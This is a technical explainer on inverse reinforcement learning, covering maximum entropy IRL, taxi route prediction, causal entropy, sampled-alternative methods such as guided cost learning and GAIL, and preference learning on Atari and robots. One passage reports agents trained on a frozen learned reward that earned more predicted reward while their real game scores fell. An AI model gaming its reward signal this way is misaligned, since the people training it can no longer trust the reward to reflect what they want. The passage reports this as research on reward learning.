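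Gleave and Toyer give another reason for preferring the distribution with the highest entropy. Suppose an opponent picks the true driver from all those with the observed averages, and the learner's loss is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the route the driver takes. Maximum entropy minimizes the learner's worst-case expected loss. In the route example, that loss is 1.09 per trip against either of the drivers above, or any other with the same averages. Any other prediction would have a higher expected loss against at least one of them. This supports the formula as a cautious forecast, but whether people actually choose this way is an empirical question.

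For the driver's ten trips, the solution is w_t ≈ 0.173 and w_c ≈ 0.69, so a unit of toll is worth about four minutes. The table compares this solution's predictions with those of two other sets of weights.

| | Observed | Zero weights | Thrifty driver | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
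| Average minutes | 28.5 | 28.75 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
| Average toll | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Two weights can match both averages, but they are not enough to reproduce all four shares exactly. The zero reward, which satisfied every inequality in Ng and Russell's formulation, is no longer a solution because it gives each route a probability of one quarter.

The estimate also changes smoothly. One more trip by A in place of B made maximum margin planning return zero weights, but here the same change lowers the value of a unit of toll from 4.0 minutes to about 3.4.

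Ten trips still leave both weights uncertain. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is roughly 0.10 for w_t and 0.30 for w_c. Their ratio is less uncertain because the two weights tend to be high or low together, but its range within one standard deviation is still about three to five and a half minutes.

If the driver had taken B every morning, scaling up weights that favour B would always improve the fit, so the learner would need a prior or a penalty to keep the weights finite. Here, the trips by A, C and D, which violated the strict inequalities, fix the scale of the weights.

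### Learning by comparison with every route

Finding the maximum-entropy distribution is the same as finding the softmax weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood is w · f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ),

the demonstrated features minus the features that the current weights predict. At the maximum the two are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When actions have certain outcomes, the log-likelihood has no false peaks, and following the gradient leads to the best fit.

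For a single demonstration τ_D, the gradient can be rearranged. The probabilities sum to one, so

∇ log P(τ_D | w) = Σ P(τ | w) [f(τ_D) − f(τ)].

Each bracket is the change in weights that most quickly raises the demonstration's return relative to one alternative. The gradient adds up these changes, each scaled in proportion to the current probability of its alternative. A demonstration therefore works as a set of pairwise preferences, in which comparisons with the most probable alternatives count most.

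One trip by route B would update the thrifty driver's weights as follows. Route A has a probability of 0.19 and is ten minutes faster than B, so it lowers w_t by 1.9. Route D is equally probable but ten minutes slower than B, so it raises w_t by 1.9. These two changes cancel, and route C lowers w_t by 0.6, so w_t falls overall. Both toll routes raise w_c, A by 0.75 and C by 0.46. Maximum margin planning would have updated the weights against only one route.

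The four routes are easy to add up, but the number of routes through a city grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working through the states instead:

1. Give every end state the value Z = 1.
2. Working backwards, compute Z(s, a) = exp(r(s)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) for each action, where s′ is the next state, and then Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a) over the actions.
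3. Set the probability of each action to Z(s, a) / Z(s).
4. Working forwards from the start, use these probabilities to compute how often the learner expects to be in each state at each step.
5. Add up the expected visits to each state and multiply them by its features.

Z(s) is the partition function for the routes that remain from s, so Z at the start is the full denominator. Suppose the driver first chooses between a toll road, which then splits into A and C, and a free road, which splits into B and D. With the thrifty driver's weights, the backward pass gives Z = e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴·⁵ = 0.029 for the toll road and e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ = 0.068 for the free one. The driver takes the toll road with probability 0.029/0.097, or 0.30, and then A with probability 0.62, so A's overall probability is 0.19. The forward pass multiplies the toll road's 0.30 by the toll of 4 to get the expected toll of 1.2.

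Both passes still have to visit every state and require a model of the environment. Later methods for robots with continuous movements estimate the denominator from sampled trajectories.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. They matched the data to a road map of Pittsburgh and split it into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30 per cent because the trips were very short, went in circles or had noisy data. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. As far as they knew, no one had tried IRL on so many demonstrations before.

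The map had more than 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next. Twenty-two features recorded the miles driven by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counted each kind of turn. Every trip had its own destination, but the researchers assumed that a left turn or a mile of motorway had the same weight on all of them. This let them learn one set of weights from thousands of slightly different tasks.

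Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route. The fastest-route baseline was not trained and estimated travel times from road speeds. The action-level model used Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule, and the researchers scored both its most probable route and the route with the lowest learned cost.

| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
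|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the researchers report that the differences were statistically significant. In route matching, though, its lead over the action-level model was small: about one percentage point in distance matched and two in the share of trips closely matched. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs, which both models did.

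The gap in log probability looks larger. A typical observed route has a probability of about one in 940 under maximum entropy and one in 2,700 under the action-level model. Some of that gap may arise because Ziebart and colleagues, to save time and avoid loops, trained their maximum entropy model on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every path up to some length. Excluding poor routes leaves more probability for the good ones.

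Because the model gives probabilities, it can also infer a driver's destination from part of a trip. For each possible destination, the learner sums the exponentiated returns of all routes there from the driver's current position, divides by the same sum for routes from the starting point, and multiplies by the destination's prior probability. Driving west wastes time if the destination is in the east, so eastern destinations become less probable. In one example with five destinations, a westward drive left only two plausible, and the prior largely determined which was more probable.

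### A choice of route or a choice at every turn

Both probabilistic models in the taxi experiment make better options more likely, but one applies softmax to whole paths and the other to individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good paths between two points. Paths 1 and 2 share a road at first and then split, while path 3 follows a separate road from the start. Softmax over whole paths gives each path a probability of one third. Softmax over actions gives each of the two starting roads a probability of one half, so path 3 gets 50 per cent and paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The action-based probabilities can change on the return journey, because the paths may branch in a different order.

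Language researchers had already seen this effect in sequence labelling and called it label bias. It can make a better path less probable than a worse one because the better path passes through more junctions. In the map with a toll road and a free road, routes A and D have the same return for the thrifty driver, but the action-level rule gives A a probability of 0.17 and D a probability of 0.20 because D shares its first road with the best route.

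The results differ because the two rules treat the driver's later choices differently. The action-level rule values the toll road at −4, the return of the better route along it, as if the driver might go wrong at this junction but never afterwards. The backward pass values it at log 0.029, or about −3.5, because it counts every route along the toll road. Applying softmax one action at a time can therefore match softmax over whole paths if the action values include the noise in later choices.

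The 50–25–25 split is sometimes a better prediction than equal shares for equal paths. Most people would expect it if paths 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a small park they passed. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and later work on near-duplicate trajectories revived it.

### When the outcome is partly luck

A driver can choose a route but not the traffic on it. Suppose one road takes either 20 or 60 minutes, with equal probability, and another always takes 40. A driver with w_t = 0.1 gets an average return of −4 from both. The 2008 model scores each road by adding up the exponentiated returns of its complete trajectories, each multiplied by the probability of its random outcomes. The uncertain road scores 0.5e⁻² + 0.5e⁻⁶ = 0.069 and the certain one e⁻⁴ = 0.018, so the model predicts that the driver will take the uncertain road 79 per cent of the time.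 Nearly all of the uncertain road's score comes from the 20-minute trip, which the model treats as if the driver could choose light traffic.

Ziebart and his co-authors presented this version as an approximation for cases in which randomness has little effect on behaviour, and their taxi map had no randomness. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). The earlier version maximises the entropy of a whole trajectory, which Gleave and Toyer show splits into the uncertainty in the agent's actions and the uncertainty in how the environment responds. It therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, calls the second, unwanted part "bonus entropy".

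Causal entropy keeps only the part that belongs to the agent:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_(t−1)).

Each term measures the uncertainty in one action given what has happened up to that point. Ordinary conditional entropy would also let the action depend on future states, so the driver's choice of road could depend on traffic that has not yet formed.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the demonstrated features leads to three equations:

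Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

The first sum runs over next states and the other two over actions. In ordinary planning, V(s) would use the largest Q(s, a). Here it uses the log of the summed exponentials, which is close to the largest value when one action is clearly best and above it when several are similar. Researchers call these the soft Bellman equations because this log-sum is a softened maximum. Apart from the discount factor and Euler's constant, V has the same form as the value of an engine's mileage in Rust's model.

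The new model differs from the 2008 one in its equation for Q. The 2008 backward pass averages exp(V) over the random outcomes and then takes the logarithm, so one very good outcome can dominate. The new one averages V itself, which gives −4 for both roads, so the driver takes each half the time. When outcomes aren't random, there is nothing to average, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) confirms that the two models are then identical. The gradient is still the demonstrated features minus the expected features.

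Ziebart and colleagues proved that the result minimises the worst-case log loss when the learner must predict each action before seeing what happens next. This extends the guarantee for single choices to sequences with random outcomes. The 2008 approximation does not have this extended guarantee.

"Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy" (2010) tests its method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The demonstrations were five 100-step attempts to hover, made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes such noisy flight optimal. The controller optimized for the costs learned with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. In this task the cost is quadratic and the noise makes the demonstrations worse without making them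 look aimed at another goal, so a controller that learns the right costs can leave the noise out. Systematic errors are harder to separate from preferences.

In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL. It remains in use, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to populations so large that each agent responds to the average behaviour of the rest.

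### Settling for nearly the best

Maximum entropy can also describe the demonstrator instead of the learner's ignorance. Jeon and colleagues began with Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and knowledge satisfice, which means that they accept an option that is good enough. They modelled such a person as someone whose average return falls short of the best by a fixed amount ε. The learner then looks for the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies

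Σ P(τ) R(τ) = max R(τ) − ε.

A single constraint on return now replaces the separate constraints on each feature. Its multiplier is β, and the same derivative as before gives P(τ) ∝ exp(βR(τ)). For the thrifty driver, β falls to zero when the average loss reaches 0.875, the expected loss from choosing routes at random. A larger loss requires a negative β, meaning the driver favours worse routes. Later methods use the link between loss and β to estimate a separate β for each demonstrator.

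The derivation replaces Simon's threshold with probabilities that fall gradually as the loss grows. Someone with a threshold would take any route above it and none below. If the thrifty driver accepted anything within 1 of the best return, A, B and D would each have a probability of one third and C would have none, for an average loss of 0.67. Softmax with the same average loss gives B a probability of 0.41 and C 0.16. Both drivers satisfy the constraint on the average, and the learner gets softmax only by assuming nothing beyond that constraint.

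The formula also doesn't determine whether the driver lost anything by not always taking B. If each unit of toll counts as four minutes, the ten trips averaged the equivalent of 33.3 minutes, while always taking B would have averaged 30. For Jeon and colleagues, the extra 3.3 minutes a day measure how far the driver falls short of the best choice. In McFadden's model, the driver lost nothing, because on the mornings when they took A, C or D, that route was the best one for reasons the learner could not see.

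## 2011–2019: demonstrations compared with sampled alternatives

Ziebart and colleagues computed the partition function by visiting every state, using a model of where each action leads. This works for a road map but not for a robot arm. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) used 26 numbers to describe a simulated arm pushing a peg into a hole, covering the arm's joint angles, the peg's position and the speed of both. Rounding each number to one of ten values would give 10²⁶ states. The learner would also need an accurate model of how the peg scrapes against the table.

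Researchers therefore began to compare demonstrations with a sample of alternatives instead of every alternative. Their methods differ mainly in where the sample comes from and how the learner makes the comparison.

### Estimating the denominator

Importance sampling estimates a large sum from a few of its terms. If the learner draws M trajectories from a distribution q, then

Z(w) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

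Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every trajectory, but a single estimate can be far off.

Suppose a city has 10,000 routes to work. Ten have a return of −3 and the rest are long detours with a return of −15, so Z, the sum of exp(R) over all routes, is about 0.50. A learner that draws 100 routes at random misses all ten good ones about 90 per cent of the time. It then estimates Z at 0.003, which gives each good route a "probability" of 16. If the sample includes one good route, the estimate is about 5, or ten times too high. The ideal sampling distribution q is proportional to exp(R), because every draw then gives the correct value of Z, but the learner doesn't know R and is trying to find it.

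Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling to avoid the need for a model. They start from a baseline policy, such as choosing actions at random, which produces trajectories with distribution Q. Among all distributions whose feature averages lie within a tolerance ε_i of the demonstrated ones, they choose the P that minimises

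Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)].

This quantity, the relative entropy, measures how far P departs from the baseline. The solution is

P(τ | w) = Q(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w),

which is the softmax over trajectories with each option scaled by its baseline probability. If Q is uniform, it is the maximum-entropy distribution again.

Q(τ) is the product of two parts, the probabilities of the baseline's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The learner does not know the second part. But if it collects its sample by running some policy π in the real environment, the same unknown factor appears in the numerator and denominator of each importance weight and cancels. What remains is

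weight of τ_j ∝ [U(τ_j) / π(τ_j)] exp(w · f(τ_j)),

where U(τ_j) and π(τ_j) are the probabilities of the actions in τ_j under the baseline and the sampling policy. The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the weighted average over the sample, with a small pull towards zero on each reward weight that comes from the tolerances. The learner has to be able to try things out, but it does not have to predict what will happen.

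Because Q includes the environment's responses, the method treats luck as the 2008 model did. With a baseline that uses each road half the time, the method again predicts that the driver will take the road with unpredictable traffic on 79 per cent of trips.

Boularias and colleagues tested their method in a 50-by-50 grid. Given ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories, it recovered a reward function similar to the true one. Maximum entropy IRL first had to learn a model from the random trajectories. That model was inaccurate, the method missed the reward at the goal, and the resulting policy had an average reward of zero. On a simulated racetrack, where the model was easier to learn, both methods performed nearly as well as the expert.

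They also tried a toy in which a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the player swings the ball up to catch it. They recorded 17 human movements, used ten as demonstrations, and altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed the cup. Once the learner had sampled 1,000 trajectories, a search that started from these misses and used the learned reward led to a catch every time. A model-free version of maximum margin planning needed more samples. However, one of the features recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success, so the goal was already specified and the learner had to find a good weight for it.

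### Sampling where the reward is high

A fixed sampling policy becomes less useful as tasks get harder, since random movements of a robot arm almost never put a plate in a rack. Finn and colleagues let the sampling policy follow the reward as the learner revised it. Their algorithm starts with a random controller, or one fitted to the demonstrations, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the controller on the robot and add the new trajectories to the sample.
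2. Adjust the reward to make the demonstrations more probable relative to the whole sample.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward.

The third step brings q closer to the ideal distribution for the current reward. A limit on how far the controller can change in one round keeps it from adapting too much to an early, inaccurate reward. The reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters that takes the robot's state as input instead of engineer-designed features.

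When the learner used small batches of samples, it also had to include the demonstrations among the alternatives. Suppose the thrifty driver took B, the sample contains only A and D, and the driver's weights are multiplied by k. B's return is −3k, while A and D each have a return of −4k. B's estimated log-probability is then k plus a constant, so the learner can improve the fit without limit by increasing k. If the sample also includes B, the denominator includes B's return too, and the fit levels off as k grows. Finn and colleagues report that without this correction the objective often became unbounded in practice.

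One test of the importance weights used 40 demonstrations from known distributions, in which a simulated point mass travelled to a target. With the weights, the learner recovered both the average path and the variation around it. Without them, it found a similar average path but considerably overestimated the variation, a mistake that leads a learner to treat a careful demonstrator as careless.

A flexible reward function can also fit the demonstrations in too many ways. To limit this, the researchers penalised reward functions that changed abruptly along a trajectory, and those under which the demonstrations did not progress steadily towards higher reward. In simulation, the arm failed to insert the peg without the first penalty. The second penalty adds to softmax choice the assumption that the demonstrator is always getting closer to a goal. This is reasonable for putting away a plate but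 wouldn't suit a task that requires moving away from the target first.

The robot experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided one arm by hand through 20 to 30 examples of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. When the researchers tried writing a reward for this themselves, the robot cracked a plate. In the other task, it had to pour almonds into a cup it could locate only with its camera. The score for pouring was the percentage of almonds that ended up in the cup.

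| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: its own controller | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Relative entropy IRL used the same kind of neural network and at least as many samples, so the main difference was where the samples came from. In the simulated tasks, more samples generally did not help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same distribution.

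The results in the last column are less encouraging. IRL aims to recover a reward function that still applies in new situations, but the reward learned for pouring worked poorly when a new controller had to rely on it. For such tasks, the researchers suggest keeping the original controller and discarding the reward. The method then becomes a way to imitate the demonstrator, using the reward only to train the controller.

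### A classifier in place of the denominator

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) aims at imitation. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two, and the classifier has to detect subtler differences as the learner improves. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* described Abbeel and Ng's search for weights in similar terms, but Ho and Ermon use a neural network as the classifier and update the learner by one small step each round instead of solving the task afresh.

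The connection to softmax choice follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of a collection of trajectories comes from the demonstrator and half from the learner, whose policy produces τ with probability q(τ). If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, the probability that τ is a demonstration is

g(τ) = [exp(R(τ)) / Z] / [exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)].

This has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula, but the two options are different: they are two possible sources of one trajectory. The log-odds that τ is a demonstration are

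log [g(τ) / (1 − g(τ))] = R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

A classifier of this form learns the reward weights w, and treats log Z as one more number to learn. Training maximises the average of log g over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − g) over the learner's trajectories. With R = w · f, the gradient for w is

E_demo[(1 − g) f] − E_q[g f] = f̃ − (E_demo[g f] + E_q[g f]).

The first term on the right is the demonstrated feature average, as in the softmax likelihood. The bracket estimates the average that the current weights predict, using importance sampling from an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner trajectories. Each trajectory has importance weight 2g(τ). The density of the demonstrations is unknown, so the formula uses the current softmax model in its place. The classifier therefore performs the same calculation as guided cost learning, which also counts the demonstrations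 among the alternatives.

If the learner's policy already matches the softmax distribution for the current weights, g is one half for every trajectory. The gradient is then

½ (f̃ − E_q[f]),

exactly half the gradient of the softmax log-likelihood. The learner moves its weights in the same direction without ever adding up the partition function.

In the ten trips of the driving example, the driver took A, B, C and D in shares of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The learner starts by choosing at random. The table gives the output of the best possible classifier as the learner improves.

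| Route | g at the start | Log-odds at the start | Log-odds once the learner matches | Log-odds + log q, at either time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | −0.22 | 0 | −1.61 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.29 | −0.92 | 0 | −2.30 |
| D | 0.29 | −0.92 | 0 | −2.30 |

At first, a learner that uses the log-odds as its reward shifts towards B. Once it takes each route as often as the driver does, the classifier can do no better than chance, and every route has a reward of zero. Ho and Ermon's reward, −log(1 − g), also becomes the same for every route when g is one half. The final classifier contains no information about the driver's dislike of tolls and couldn't train a second learner. The training signal also disappears when the learner matches the demonstrator's performance, so it can't help the learner do better. Later methods try to exceed the demonstrator's performance by adding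 noise to a policy and ranking the results.

The last column does not change, because adding log q removes the learner's own habits from the classifier's output and leaves R(τ) − log Z. Fu, Luo and Levine used this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their classifier judges one step at a time and has the form

g = exp(F) / [exp(F) + π(a | s)],

where π is the learner's known policy and F is a neural network. At the end of training the classifier is still reduced to guessing, but F is not constant and can serve as a reward.

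F can still contain the bonuses for entering and leaving states that Ng, Harada and Russell described. These are harmless in the original environment but can mislead the learner when the environment changes, because they depend on where each action leads. Fu and his co-authors therefore split F into three parts,

F(s, s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb the bonuses and r can transfer. They proved that r matches the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, actions have certain outcomes, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect. This is a partial answer to the poor transfer in the almond task, where the outcomes were not certain and thirty examples had to stand for the demonstrator's whole distribution.

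### Turning Atari demonstrations into pairs

A simpler approach is to record the comparison as data. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined demonstrations with pairwise preferences on nine Atari games. The agent, which never saw the score, first learned to imitate an expert game tester's recordings and then played by itself. An annotator compared pairs of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds each) from its play. A neural network learned a reward from these labels using the Bradley–Terry model, with each clip's return equal to the sum of its predicted rewards. The agent trained on that reward, and the annotator continued to label pairs from its newer play.

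In one set of runs, the researchers also created labels from the demonstrations. They paired each clip from the annotator's first batch with a random demonstration clip and recorded the demonstration as preferred. Each pair in that batch contained two clips, so it produced two automatic labels. The full schedule had 500 human labels at the start and 6,300 later, and the automatic labels added 1,000. These made up two thirds of the data when the reward model was first trained, but only about 13 per cent by the end. The researchers assumed that a person could label 750 pairs an hour, so the automatic labels saved about 80 minutes of work.

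These labels require a stronger assumption than IRL usually does. Under softmax choice, a whole demonstration probably has a high return compared with other ways of doing the same task. An automatic label ranks a random second and a half of the demonstration above a random second and a half of the agent's play, even if the two clips come from different parts of the game. If the human is walking down an empty corridor in one clip and the agent scores in the other, the label is wrong. The reward model allows for a 10 per cent chance that any label is random, which limits the damage from occasional errors but not from a consistent bias.

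The automatic labels improved performance in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find by exploring. They reduced performance in Breakout and made no significant difference in most of the other games. The table compares the demonstrator's average score with that of agents given the full schedule and automatic labels.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent | Effect of automatic labels |
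|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Helped |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Helped |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Hurt |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | No significant difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | No significant difference |

The automatic labels helped in games where the demonstrator was far better than the agent, so the label "the demonstration is better" was usually true. In Private Eye, an agent trained on preferences without automatic labels did much worse than one trained by imitation alone. In such games, most pairs of clips contain no points, and an annotator who follows the score can only call them equal. The automatic labels still favour the places the demonstrator visited, which probably guided the agent towards them.

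Ibarz and colleagues attribute the harm that automatic labels did in Breakout to poor demonstrations. A strong player knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks and lets the ball bounce around behind it, which their tester never did. But the tester also played Pong poorly, losing or at best drawing every game, and the automatic labels did no significant harm there, so poor demonstrations alone do not explain the effect. The labels may have done less harm in Pong because the agent could learn the game from very few labels by a simulated annotator, with or without demonstrations. Breakout scores also varied a lot between runs, and the researchers ran each condition only three times.

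All the runs with automatic labels used a simulated annotator that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score. Human annotators, who mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs, took part only in runs without automatic labels, so the experiment doesn't test how automatic labels combine with human ones. The idea reappeared in language models, with a human-written answer in place of the demonstration clip and the model's own answer as the alternative.

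### What a sample cannot rule out

A full IRL objective compares the demonstration with everything the demonstrator could have done, but a sampled one compares it only with what the learner has tried. If the learner has seen only route A, the driver's choice of route B implies that w_c ≥ 2.5w_t. This still allows weights that make the driver enjoy sitting in traffic, because only route D contradicts them. With two weights, adding that one route is enough to rule them out. A neural network, however, can assign a high reward to behaviour that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the sample, and nothing in the training data will correct it.

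Drawing more samples from the same policy does little to correct the learned reward for behaviours that the policy rarely produces. If 1,000 trajectories contain no instance of some behaviour, then with 95 per cent confidence it occurs in less than about 0.3 per cent of the policy's trajectories, but the samples give no information about its return. Training a new policy on the learned reward searches for high returns, so it tends to find behaviours for which the reward is too high.

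Ibarz and colleagues observed this directly. They took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not significantly improve performance in any game, although a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, finding ways to earn more and more predicted reward while their real scores fell. The automatic labels had helped in these three games, but they covered only comparisons between the demonstrations and the first agent's clumsy play.

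In the original runs, the annotator saw such behaviour once it became common and could label it as bad. Guided cost learning and adversarial imitation do something similar without an annotator, because they add the learner's newest behaviour to the alternatives that the demonstrations must score higher than. This protection lasts only as long as training continues.

The sample may also differ from the demonstrations in ways unrelated to the task. When a person moves a robot's arm by hand, the camera images look different from those of the robot moving alone. A learner could use this difference to tell the two apart without learning anything about the task. Finn and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to learning rewards from images, and their attempt to use raw pixels failed because too many rewards fitted the data.

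### Asking about what the demonstration left open

A robot can also choose alternatives that would resolve a particular uncertainty and ask the person to compare them, rather than drawing alternatives from its own attempts. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of this called DemPref. The person first demonstrates the task by remote control, and the robot uses the demonstration to form a prior over the reward weights. It then shows the person pairs of trajectories, asks which is better, and updates the prior with the Bradley–Terry model. After the trip by B, for example, it might ask whether the driver would pay a toll of 1 to save five minutes. If the driver says no, that suggests a unit of toll is worth at least five minutes, twice the limit that the trip established.

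For n demonstrations, the prior is

P(w) ∝ exp(β Σ w · f(τ_i)), with the sum running over the n demonstrations,

for weights of length at most 1. This is the numerator of the softmax likelihood without the partition function, even though the partition function also depends on w. Leaving it out removes the alternatives from the calculation. For the trip by B, the exponent is −30βw_t, so the prior favours drivers who enjoy being on the road and says nothing about tolls. It would also change if every route took ten minutes longer, which would not affect a softmax driver's choice. The comparisons that follow can correct such a prior, and a small β keeps it weak, but it is only a rough summary of what the demonstration shows.

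Even so, using demonstrations reduced the number of comparisons needed in simulation. With one demonstration, the robot needed 10 comparisons to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in the first two tasks but worse in the third. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

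Fifteen people then trained a real one-armed Fetch robot to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. With simulated users, the two systems had learned about equally well from these amounts. Participants rated the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

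The real participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which may explain why demonstrations worked less well for them than for simulated users. Some of the robots trained by IRL did not reach for the target. Palan and colleagues found that these robots had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which in one test stood closer than it had during training. The demonstrations all used one arrangement of the table, so they could not show how much risk was worth taking in another.

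The first version of DemPref asked people to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing pairs for which it could not predict the answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proved that two identical trajectories satisfy this criterion perfectly, because the person can only pick between them at random. The paper instead chose questions that maximise the expected information about the weights, which favours questions that the robot cannot predict but the person can answer with confidence. Participants rated these questions as easier in studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people with the real arm. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the new questions.

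Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before comparison questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen one can choose a better question. This clearly holds for a single question but is less certain for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning the later ones, and the best question now may not lead to the best series. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

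## 2011–2021: demonstrators with systematic errors

Softmax choice allows only for random mistakes. A softmax driver takes bad routes less often than good ones, so a learner can identify the best route after watching enough trips. People also make recurring mistakes, such as holding false beliefs, putting off unpleasant tasks and planning only a few steps ahead. Watching them for longer only gives the learner more examples of the same mistakes.

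If the driver with w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 0.2 thinks the toll is 8 when it is really 4, the driver counts 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 against each toll road. A learner that assumes the driver knows the price explains the same 1.6 as 4 × 0.4, and infers that a unit of toll is worth four minutes to the driver when it is worth two. This fits the driver's choices perfectly, so more trips only make the learner more confident. If the learner then drives the car itself, it takes B every day, though A is slightly better for the driver.

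### Random slips

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis handled the easier case of a demonstrator who makes random errors. They gave β a prior, where Ramachandran and Amir had fixed it in advance, so the learner could estimate both how careful the demonstrator was and what the demonstrator wanted. Their sampler draws a reward function and a value of β from the priors and computes the resulting softmax policy. It then accepts or rejects the pair by the same kind of rule as PolicyWalk, comparing how probable the demonstration is under the new policy and under the current one.

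They tested the sampler on random mazes and other randomly generated MDPs, with demonstrators who followed the softmax rule. The learner then acted optimally for the reward function it had inferred. It consistently did better than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal, because it could act on the demonstrator's preferences without repeating the mistakes. Ng and Russell's linear programme and PolicyWalk did no better than the demonstrator on average, and often much worse. Syed and Schapire's algorithm performed close to the demonstrator's level but never above it.

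The comparison favoured the new sampler, whose assumption about the demonstrators was exactly right. The tested version of PolicyWalk also scored reward functions by the values of the demonstrated actions without dividing by a sum over the other actions, which may explain some of its poor results. But an analyst can replace the framework's softmax with any other link between rewards and policies, including one with a built-in bias.

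### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents with two biases, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of discounting. With k = 1 per day, the person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 (3.44 and 3.23). On day 30, they change their mind and take the 100.

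Their main example is a walk across a small grid to find a meal. Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but turns off and eats at a doughnut shop, D2. An identical shop, D1, is nearer her starting point. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to D1, and if she had wanted the café, she would have kept walking.

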